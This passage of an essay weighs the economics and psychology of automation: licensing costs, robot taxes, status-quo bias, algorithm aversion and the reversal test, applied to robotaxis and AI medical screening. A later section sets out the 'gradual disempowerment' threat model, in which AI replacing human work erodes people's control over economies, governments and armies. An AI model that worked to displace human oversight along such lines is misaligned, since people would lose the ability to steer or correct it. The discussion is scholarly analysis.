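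Labour economist Morris Kleiner co-wrote a national study for the Institute for Justice, an advocacy group that opposes much licensing. The study put the deadweight loss from licensing at $6.2 to $7.1 billion a year and "misallocated resources" at $184 to $197 billion. The larger figure seems to include licensed workers' extra earnings, on the theory that people waste resources to get and keep a licence. But the study also calls those earnings "a transfer of wealth from consumers to licensees". The same dollar can't be both wasted and transferred, so the larger figure probably overstates what society loses.

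Kleiner later used a more careful method in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023), which compared occupations that some states license and others don't. The paper estimated that licensing destroys 12% of an occupation's surplus, the value that workers and customers get from it beyond what they give up. Workers bear 70% of the loss, partly because higher wages don't fully make up for the training they need. Customers bear only 30%, because they value licensed workers more, which offsets 80% of the price increase.

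Monitors would need little training, so the workers' result probably doesn't apply to them. The customers' result might apply, since some nervous passengers would pay extra to have a person in the front seat. But those passengers can already take an Uber, so they don't need a rule requiring a monitor in every robotaxi.

A rule requiring extra staff can cost little when each worker serves many customers, as on railways. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety in the United States, adopted a rule requiring two crew members on most trains. If the second person costs $60 an hour and the train carries 4,000 tons of freight at 25 miles per hour, the added cost is 0.06 cents for each ton carried one mile, or a little over 1% of what American railways typically charge. However, the safety case for the rule was weak. When the agency first proposed such a rule in 2016,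 it admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe.

The contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified in February 2025 raises wages by 62% over six years and bars full automation. Such a ban may not raise ports' costs much. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The future of automated ports* (2018) that automation cut ports' operating costs by 15 to 35% but also cut their productivity by 7 to 15%.

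Evidence on rules against medical AI is weaker. Justin Leventhal of the American Consumer Institute, an advocacy group, argues in RealClearHealth's *The War on Medical AI Is Raising Your Healthcare Bill* that requiring a human to review every AI result keeps specialists a bottleneck, but he does not estimate the cost. The cost may be small in breast screening, since AI would free little radiologist time in Norway.

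### The people who go without

An average price rise doesn't show who stops buying. Institute for Justice's *Steep Consumer and Economic Costs With Limited Benefits* cites research finding that some childcare licensing rules reduced the number of centres in poorer areas and improved their quality in richer ones. If a monitor rule had similar effects, wealthier passengers would get supervised rides while poorer passengers relied on buses.

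A staffing rule can also leave people with no service when no workers are available. An Oregon petrol station operator told Fortune that smoke and heat made it hard for attendants to stay outside, and that the labour shortage left it unclear whether the station could open the next day. A robotaxi that needs a monitor could similarly strand passengers like Justin Salisbury if no monitor is available.

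Going without a dangerous unlicensed service can save lives. The Institute for Justice acknowledges evidence that licensing midwives in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers and babies, though it also cites evidence that restricting the number of midwives reduces access to care. The midwives' case supports a rule requiring a person to be present only where that person makes the service safer.

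### The economic case for slower automation

Some economists argue that companies automate too much or too fast even when safety is not at stake. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), distinguish two effects of a new machine. It displaces workers from their tasks, but it makes production cheaper, which raises demand for workers in other tasks. A "so-so" technology is just good enough for a company to adopt but saves so little that the second effect is weak. Self-checkout machines are a common example, because workers lose their jobs and customers gain almost nothing.

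Waymo's high fares suggest that robotaxis might have been so-so on cost in 2025. But they also avoid injuries, so the label "so-so" fits them less well than it fits self-checkout machines.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, make a different argument for slowing automation, which holds even when the machine is very good. It requires that displaced workers take a long time to move into other occupations and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. A company might value $100 next year at $95 today, while a driver who can't pay the rent might accept $70 today. When companies decide whether to automate, they therefore give early income losses less weight than the workers who bear them do. If the government could fully make up those losses with payments, there would be no reason to slow automation.

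In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the American economy, the best policy is a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to almost nothing by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Society as a whole gains 0.20%. Their 2022 working paper put the gain at 4%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how they build the model. Paying the average displaced worker about $20,000 would help that worker as much as the tax does, though they warn that this would cost far more than the United States now spends on such payments.

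Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, analyze a robot tax as a way to reduce inequality. In their model, a government can tax income but can't set a separate tax for each type of worker. Robots lower some workers' wages relative to others', so taxing robots narrows the gap in a way that income tax can't. But the tax also makes production less efficient, so the best rate balances lower inequality against lost efficiency. Their published estimate of that rate is 1 to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?* They also find that the best rate may fall as robots improve and spread, even if inequality grows.

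A monitor rule would cost far more than any of these taxes. If a robotaxi cost $150,000, a 3.7% tax would be a one-time $5,550 and a 7% tax would be $10,500, while a monitor would cost at least $45,000 every year. The models support slowing automation moderately, for a limited time, when displaced workers can't get help otherwise. They leave out the influence that workers may lose with their jobs, which could justify a higher tax. But they also leave out injuries, so the best tax on a machine that prevents crashes should be lower than on one that only saves wages.

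## Testing a refusal for status-quo bias

People may have a good reason to refuse automation that would save lives and money, such as the income drivers would lose. Or they may refuse it out of status-quo bias, the preference for an option only because it is the current one. People seldom notice this bias in themselves, because they can nearly always find another reason for what they already prefer.

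### Sticking with what exists

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, a highway safety commission had to split its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Students saw the same four possible splits, but some were told that one of them was the commission's present policy. Among students told that the present policy was 70% for cars and 30% for roads, 52% chose that split. So did 18% of students who were told of no present policy and 16% of those told that it was a different split.

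Across all the questions, the results roughly fitted a simple rule:

share choosing an option as the status quo = 17% + 0.83 × share choosing it on equal terms

If half of people would choose an option on equal terms, about 59% therefore choose it when it is the status quo. For an option that only 9% would choose on equal terms, the share rises to about a quarter.

Real choices showed a similar pattern. Harvard employees could change their health plan every year, but only about 3% did. The oldest plan was chosen by 10% of new staff, while 31% of longer-serving staff were still in it, and the gap also appeared among people of the same age. Some employees had a reason to stay, though. When the same insurer offered a cheaper plan that let members keep their doctors, several hundred switched to it.

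Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans and found a clear bias in three. The exception was the colour of a new car, where the buyer only had to tell the dealer to change it and knew exactly what would arrive. In the other three, participants could suspect drawbacks that the question didn't mention, such as the trouble of moving house for a new job. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be sensible caution about such drawbacks.

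Omission bias is a related error, in which people judge harm that someone does as worse than equal or greater harm that someone allows. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes an experiment with a similar result. People preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. That choice makes sense only if the harm is more than 100 times as bad as an ineffective dose. The experimenters attributed the preference to a feeling of betrayal when something meant to protect people hurts them. A robotaxi advertised as safe could provoke the same feeling when it kills someone.

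The two biases usually favour the same option, since keeping things as they are seldom requires anybody to act. Minneapolis was an exception if, as some council members thought, driverless cars were already legal there. Doing nothing would then have let the cars in, and the council would have had to act to keep drivers in the front seat.

### Judging a machine's mistakes

Many people avoid relying on an algorithm even when it does better than a person, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants predicted from business students' applications how well the students had done on their course. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants then decided whether their bonus should depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

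Before choosing, some participants saw how the model had done, some saw how the person had done, some saw both, and some saw neither. The model was more accurate on average in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and almost twice as large in the other two experiments, about airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both results, 83% saw the model do better. Yet as a group, the 741 were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. In one experiment, this gap was no longer statistically significant when the analysis excluded those who had seen the human do better.

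Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, but they usually didn't lose confidence in a person after seeing that person make larger ones. They were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose judgement the algorithm would replace, though the evidence for this is a comparison between two separate experiments. If they are right, drivers and radiologists may be poor judges of the machines that could replace them, even when they know the work well.

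Losing trust in a machine after one error can be reasonable, because every car in a fleet can share the same fault. But that reason doesn't apply in these experiments, where participants could see both records and still chose the worse one.

In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested how much of the aversion is status-quo bias. They asked 594 Americans to judge a college admissions method that had missed 16 of 30 applicants who went on to fail. Participants read that the college conventionally used either human officers or an algorithm, and that either an officer or an algorithm had made the mistakes. They rated how serious the mistakes were and how concerned they were on a scale from 1 to 6.

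| The convention | Rating when the algorithm erred | Rating when the human erred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| An algorithm | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

Making the algorithm the convention removed about 60% of the difference. Across this study and a second one, with 1,199 participants, it sometimes removed the difference entirely, and people became more likely to recommend the algorithm than the human for future use. But the researchers also described the conventional method as ten years old, widely used and essential to the system. Those details give people some reason to trust it, so the experiment doesn't isolate status-quo bias.

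Some resistance is a rational response to incentives. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker who can follow a more accurate algorithm or override it. A worker who always follows it gives the employer no evidence of skill and little reason to keep paying, so in the model the worker sometimes overrides the algorithm even when it is more likely to be right. The Kenyan clinical officers who ignored good alerts may have had a similar motive, although the trial didn't test for one. Ignoring a good alert worsens the patient's care even when the worker has a rational motive for doing so.

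*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that whether people reject or welcome an algorithm depends on the context, and that experts are often more averse to algorithms than other people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and the general public rejected a computer's correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. In the harder rounds, participants couldn't check the advice by eye, so refusing it then may have been reasonable.

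Two remedies seem to help. Experiments reported in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2024) found that showing people how accurate both kinds of forecast were could remove the effect of seeing them err. A council can do this cheaply by publishing the human crash rate beside the machine's. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly, but their changes may make the result worse.

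### How much safer people want a driverless car to be

Shariff and colleagues surveyed 4,566 Americans about how safe a car would have to be for them to ride in it. They asked half about a self-driving car and half about a human driver for a service such as Uber. In the first of three studies, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than average drivers. RAND's model had treated cars that safe as ready for sale.

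People's view of their own driving partly explains this. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. In the second study, which asked respondents to rank themselves, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Respondents who rated their own driving highest also demanded the most safety from self-driving cars.

In the third study, participants on average required a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. The researchers told half of them that most people overrate their own driving. This lowered people's average ranking of themselves from 73 to 61 and made them less demanding of human drivers, but it made no clear difference to how safe they required a self-driving car to be.

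These answers are a poor guide to what people will do. A safety standard at the 68th percentile would rule out about two-thirds of drivers, yet people get into strangers' cars every day without asking about their driving records. The surveys also came before driverless taxis were common. Waymo's passengers are volunteers, and their rides show that a large market exists at the present level of safety, though other people may not have changed their minds.

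Requiring some extra safety margin is reasonable, since a measured gain of 10% might reflect a true gain of zero, and a fault shared by a whole fleet can do more damage than one bad driver. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is large enough to cover both concerns on the roads where its cars have driven. Passengers who still want a larger margin can choose another ride, but a city that enforces their standard takes the choice away from everyone else.

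### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord, two philosophers at Oxford, proposed a way to check such judgements for status-quo bias. Their example was a safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Many people think that the results would be bad on balance, but almost nobody wants to make people less intelligent. Whoever holds both views must believe that our present intelligence is about right, and the test requires them to explain why. It has three steps:

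1. Take a quantity that somebody objects to changing in one direction.
2. Consider changing it in the opposite direction.
3. If that also seems bad, ask the objector why the present level should be the best one. If they have no good answer, suspect status-quo bias.

A quantity can take many values, and only a few of them are local optima, where a small move either way makes things worse. So it would be surprising if the present value happened to be one of them.

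For robotaxis, the quantity is the share of trips without a human driver. In Minneapolis that share is zero and can't fall, so the test starts instead from a hypothetical city where every car is already driverless and crashes as often as Waymo's cars do now. A council member there proposes handing a million miles a year back to human drivers to create jobs. At 40,000 miles a year per driver, that would employ 25 people. If they crashed as often as the average motorist, the proposal would also cause about three more injury crashes a year, or one for every eight jobs.

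Few councils would vote for that. A council that would reject it but also keeps robotaxis out has to explain how the two cities differ. One difference is that drivers in Minneapolis have car loans and rent to pay now, while nobody in the imagined city depends on driving for a living. That supports compensating drivers or making the change more slowly, but the argument weakens as drivers retire or find other work, so it can't justify a permanent rule. The imagined city also has no winter record, so a council worried about snow could reasonably hesitate in both cases.

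### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second version of the test for objectors who say that any change, in either direction, would be costly or risky. In it, poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment can raise it by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Letting intelligence rise has the same result as giving people the treatment when there was never any poison, so the treatment would have been good then too.

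Suppose, similarly, that a region loses many of its breast-screening radiologists and will find fewer cancers unless it changes its methods. It starts using AI to sort the scans, as in the Swedish trial, and its results stay as good as before. Five years later the region has enough radiologists again. Should it go back to having two radiologists read every scan?

Giving up the AI would nearly double the reading work and, assuming equal results, find no more cancers. Most managers would presumably keep it. If so, a region with no shortage has a reason to adopt it too. A manager who would give it up might say that radiologists lose skill when they read fewer scans, or that the region has become dependent on one supplier. These are real objections that apply just as much before adoption, when the region can still plan for them. The example doesn't cover software that clears scans with no human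 reading, because the Spanish trial didn't find equal results for it.

One weakness of using the test this way is that after five years AI sorting is itself the status quo, so managers might keep it out of the same bias the test is supposed to expose. That explanation is less convincing in the water example, where doing nothing still changes people's intelligence. A better check for screening would copy Samuelson and Zeckhauser's comparison with newly hired staff by asking planners in a region that has never offered screening, who have no old method to defend. If they would choose AI sorting after looking at the evidence, managers of established programmes need a reason to choose differently.

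### Where the tests fail

Bostrom and Ord accept that keeping the status quo is sometimes right. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings. The United States may be right to keep its customary units even if the metric system is better, because switching is expensive. But people bear a transition cost once, while the benefit continues. Risk is a reason to keep the status quo only if the expected losses from changing are larger than the expected gains. Bostrom and Ord also admit that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because it is less surprising for the best value to lie within a wide range.

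Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. Automation gives some support to the second claim. The number of robotaxis can rise or fall gradually, but whether a machine may prescribe without a doctor is a yes-or-no question, so there is no change in the opposite direction for the test to consider.

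The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 that the test attacks a straw man, because people aren't sets of separate quantities that can be adjusted one at a time without regard to their history. The same is true of jobs. Reducing the number of drivers also changes who organises, who knows the streets and who can stop work, so a test that considers only crashes leaves out much of what the objector may care about. That is a reason to name those other effects, but the objector still has to explain why the present number of drivers serves them best. Christian Weidemann argued in 2009 that the double reversal test can obscure the practical question, which is often whether the benefits outweigh the costs of the transition. That is mostly the question for the drivers in Minneapolis.

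A stronger reply is that mistakes in one direction may be easier to correct than mistakes in the other. A city that keeps human drivers this year can let robotaxis in next year, losing a year of benefit. If it lets the drivers go and later wants them back, it may not be able to get them. Someone could therefore oppose both fewer and more drivers out of caution rather than bias, without believing that today's number is perfect.

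The strength of this reply depends on the job. Cruise put safety drivers back in its cars within months of its suspension, and a city could rehire drivers fairly easily while most of its residents still hold licences. Radiologists take many years to train, so a hospital that stopped training them couldn't quickly replace them. Political influence may be even harder to recover, because people whose work nobody needs have less power to demand it back.

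The argument from irreversibility has limits even where a role is hard to restore. Deaths in crashes during the delay are irreversible too. A city's first hundred robotaxis also don't make its driving workforce impossible to restore, though losing its last hundred drivers might. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for limiting how far automation replaces drivers than for keeping out the first cars. Defenders of the argument also have to explain why a particular role would be hard to restore and why losing it would matter.

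### Trusting a machine too much

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents could accuse enthusiasts of the opposite bias, a preference for the new. A council can check for this too by imagining that robotaxis had been around for 50 years and someone had just invented the human taxi driver, then asking whether the evidence for switching to human drivers would look as good as the evidence for robotaxis does now.

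People can also rely on a machine so much that they follow it when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Shariff and colleagues mention reports that passengers in self-driving cars can quickly go from nervous to comfortable, and perhaps to trusting the car too much. Tariq and colleagues' results suggest that the danger grows after adoption, since people became more forgiving of the algorithm when it was the convention. People in a city full of robotaxis may excuse faults they would never have accepted in the first few cars.

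A label can also increase trust. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who used algorithms more in financial and healthcare tasks when the algorithms carried a "learning" label. The researchers present the label as a way to help people use good algorithms, but a company could also put it on a bad one.

Claims from sellers and promoters need the same care. For years, advocates of self-driving cars promised that the technology would cut road deaths by as much as 94%. As Shariff and colleagues explain, that figure was the share of fatal crashes in which human error was the immediate cause. It would be an accurate forecast only if the software avoided all of those crashes and caused none of its own. Waymo's crash record is a much better basis for a decision, because it comes from miles its cars have driven and outsiders can check it. Councils have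 no such record for Tesla or Zoox.

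## Judging what a human role protects

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why losing a human role might matter. It describes how many small replacements, each sensible on its own, could together cause people to lose control of their societies.

### How influence could fade

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't run without people. In their view, the second reason may matter more, though it is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society that doesn't depend on people.

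Firms need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend the wages on things they want. Labour income is about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Even a dictator needs police who will turn up for work. Ideas have also depended on people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

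AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, but AI may come to do nearly all mental work. A firm that keeps people in charge may then lose business to one that doesn't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes similar pressure on countries. A large population used to make a country powerful, but AI can turn money into labour, so power may come to depend on who has the most AI chips.

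People might not become poorer at first. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. Even then, people might live well on dividends or government payments but have little say in decisions, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which it calls absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

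Losses in one system can also speed up losses in another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence law and public attitudes, and companies that profit from AI can do the same. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports on the two companies' lobbying of New York state officials in the first half of 2026. Most of the money apparently came from an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to insurance, so the spending is poor evidence about robotaxis. Governor Hochul withdrew her robotaxi proposal anyway.

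A remedy in one system can weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about the future, and they support it with examples rather than measurements. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, through tractors and computers, so the process isn't visible there yet. The closest existing case is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes. Political scientists disagree about how much harm this does. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that oil wealth went with less democratic government. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy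 before it found oil and remains one. But oil states still need human police and clerks, so we can't learn from them what happens to a state that needs neither.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing work to machines isn't disempowerment by itself, because people may keep the right to decide, a way to replace the machine, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. A role has structural safety value if it helps to preserve one of these. It could do so in several ways, some with much better evidence than others.

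### Bargaining power

Workers have leverage when others need their labor, because they can stop working. In August 1980, strikes at the Gdańsk shipyard and elsewhere forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government banned the union after declaring martial law, but in 1989 it had to negotiate with Solidarity, and partly free elections followed. This is strong evidence that workers can sometimes win political freedom for everyone because the state needs what they produce. It is one case, though, and many strikes have failed.

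Drivers in Massachusetts won a smaller victory in 2026. Unions rallied at the State House in 2025 against a bill to allow driverless cars. Darlene Lombos, a Boston labour leader, said the cars would displace about 70,000 app-based drivers and tens of thousands of truck and delivery drivers, according to The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025). Her figures include nearly everyone who might be affected and are not a forecast for any particular year.

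Governor Maura Healey's administration then planned to legalise services like Waymo's in an economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act. Labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, met the state's economic development secretary, and the administration dropped the provision that spring. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits the reversal to the union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers. Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard and advises on transport, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

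Fagan's explanation is about drivers' votes, which they would keep if they lost their jobs. A strike would have been a weak threat, because Waymo's cars don't need drivers. But the drivers had a union only because they had a job in common, and 70,000 former drivers would be much harder to organise. The job may therefore have mattered mainly because it helped them vote as a bloc.

Other voters may have influenced Healey too. MASSterList, a newsletter on Massachusetts politics, reports a poll of 500 voters in which three-quarters opposed driverless vehicles. A coalition of unions paid for the poll, so the true figure may be lower. The union's win may be temporary, because Healey was running for re-election and in May MASSterList described her as noncommittal on driverless cars. The case is good evidence that organised workers can stop a measure that threatens them, but weak evidence that keeping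 drivers protects anybody else's influence.

### Refusing an order

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leadership. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Two years earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army jailed him, other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

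Refusal protects people when enough others refuse too, or when nobody else can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would remove this protection by running surveillance and weapons with few human operators. There is strong evidence that refusal has sometimes stopped a government, but nobody can say how often it works. Governments may also drop plans because they expect soldiers to refuse, and those cases leave little evidence.

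### Skill that fades without use

People can take over when a machine fails only if they still know how to do the work. The best evidence on whether they do comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

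Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after they began using it for other patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (confidence interval 16 to 105). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and something else may have changed over the same period. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

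A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
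|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The small differences between the first and last columns could be due to chance. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after the AI was gone, five did better and two stayed about the same. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, while the Polish estimate was 31% lower. The Norwegian measure left out smaller growths, so the doctors could still have become worse at finding those.

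Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, doctors may do worse without AI while they are still used to its help, then recover once they have to manage without it. That would be reassuring for a hospital that could cope with a few weeks of worse performance, but less so for one whose system failed overnight.

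Even if the Polish loss is real, AI could still help patients overall. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which it raised the adenoma detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If doctors' detection rate falls by 6 points whenever they work without AI, patients gain on average once AI assists more than 30 to 40% of examinations. But the Norwegian trial found no gain for experienced doctors, so nothing would offset any skill they lost.

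Neither study measured what happens when people never learn the skill. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers and students to stop investing in training for work they think machines will soon do. Doctors whose skills have declined can regain them with practice, but a country that has trained no radiologists for 15 years would have few people left to teach new ones.

### Mistakes that differ from the machine's

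A person can also catch a machine's mistakes, provided that the person makes different ones. The share of cancers that both miss is:

both miss = share the machine misses × share of those that the doctor also misses

Suppose the machine misses 10% of cancers and the doctor, working alone, misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% of cancers get past both. If the doctor trusts the machine and overlooks 90% of the cancers it misses, 9% get past both, just one percentage point fewer than with the machine alone.

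Sánchez reviews experiments that point towards the second case. People reading scans became much less accurate when AI gave wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. Doctors trained in how AI works still followed its bad advice. Most of these studies were small or simulated, so the size of the effect in ordinary practice is uncertain. A hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also performed poorly in routine use, and staff did not detect the problem. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

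People are better than AI at dismissing false alarms. In breast screening, AI working alone raised far more of them than radiologists did, though the studies covered different groups of women. A second judgement seems worth having when the person actually makes one, rather than signing off whatever the software shows.

### What work teaches voters

Bonomi (2026), in *The Division of Understanding*, considers a less obvious protection, in which people learn from their jobs and use some of that knowledge when they vote. A customs officer at a port can judge a new inspection rule, but judging a plan to expand the port requires understanding how inspections, ships and inland transport fit together. The people who coordinate them are more likely to understand this.

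Bonomi turns this into a model of elections in which candidates choose how much effort to put into good policies. If one candidate's effort is e and the other's is f, a voter with understanding b, between 0 and 1, supports the first with probability:

e^b / (e^b + f^b)

If the first candidate works twice as hard as the second, a voter with full understanding supports the first 67% of the time, a voter with half as much understanding 59%, and a voter with none 50%. Politicians have less reason to make good policy when voters can't recognise it. If the burden of effort rises with the square of that effort, halving voters' average understanding cuts the candidates' effort by about 29%.

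The effect of AI therefore depends on whose work it replaces. If it replaces specialists, more people work as coordinators and the public understands complicated policies better, whereas replacing coordinators moves people into narrower jobs and reduces that understanding. Companies have no reason to take this into account, since no employer profits from better-informed voters. In the model, they may automate coordination for a small gain in output even when automating specialist work would be better for society.

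Driving a taxi is closer to specialist work, so the model gives no reason to keep drivers and might even favour replacing them. But it assumes that displaced people find other jobs, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The model also implies that, in some cases, an easier remedy is to teach specialists more about the wider system without changing their jobs.

The evidence that jobs make people better-informed voters is thin. Dutch workers answered questions about family policy more accurately when their jobs involved relevant knowledge. In a European Central Bank survey, people with supervisory or strategic duties knew more about inflation and the bank's role. Bonomi warns that neither study tested whether such knowledge makes elections work better, and that neither proves the jobs caused the knowledge. Well-informed people may be more likely to get such jobs.

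### Why the danger may be smaller

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from their adoption. Adoption is slowest because organisations have to change how they work, and they change most cautiously where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain necessary as machines take over tasks, with more human work consisting of instructing and checking AI, just as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. Companies have their own reason to keep control, since systems that often go wrong are bad for business.

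If they are right, people will still be needed, though in different ways, and there is time to respond. Some of the evidence so far supports them. Waymo still accounts for a tiny share of American driving, and doctors in Utah were still checking the chatbot's prescription renewals in July. AI has improved very quickly since they wrote, but their argument is mainly about how fast people adopt it.

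The claim about supervision is less convincing. One person who watches many cars replaces many drivers, so supervision can preserve control without preserving many jobs. Competition could also push companies to supervise less as the machines become more reliable. The main dispute is whether human supervisors will still add anything when AI can check other AI better than they can.

Others accept that jobs may go but think politics can still protect people. The legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose companies that AI systems would run and humans would own. They answer the objection that such companies would speed up disempowerment by arguing that, without new rules, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax AI-run companies and give the money to displaced workers or to everyone. Voters could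 ban AI from critical sectors, or let an AI-run company grow only as its safety record improved.

Pensioners give this reply some support, since most no longer work, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote. But pensioners live in a society that still depends on workers, many of whom expect to retire on the same terms. Arbel and colleagues also don't explain why a government would keep obeying voters it no longer needed. A vote has force because officials count it honestly, judges uphold the result and soldiers accept it. Votes and taxes can therefore replace much of what a driver's job protects, but they are a poorer substitute for human judges and soldiers, because they depend on those judges and soldiers to work.

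A rule in one place may also just move the work elsewhere. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* warns that driverless cars could become common in Republican states while many Democratic states restrict them. A taxi ride in Boston has to happen in Boston, so a state ban would keep those jobs for a while. It would do little to stop the national decline in drivers' influence, because Waymo would keep growing in other states. Work such as reading scans is easier to move, because a hospital can send the images abroad if the rules allow it.

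A city's refusal therefore protects much less than its supporters may hope, unless many other places refuse too. Courts are different because a country's legal disputes don't move abroad when its judges are slow. Armies are the hardest case. Kulveit and colleagues expect military rivalry to create especially strong pressure to automate, so a country may feel least able to keep humans in its army, where their power to refuse orders matters most.

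### Five questions to ask of a role

These differences suggest five questions for anyone who claims that a particular job protects people's influence:

1. Can the person in the job refuse to do it, without someone simply overruling them?
2. Does a refusal matter to anyone with power?
3. Would the skill be hard to rebuild if it disappeared?
4. Would the machines fail together, because they share software, a supplier or a controller?
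5. Is the role one of many that give people similar influence? If so, losing it takes away little by itself, though the loss matters more as fewer such roles remain.

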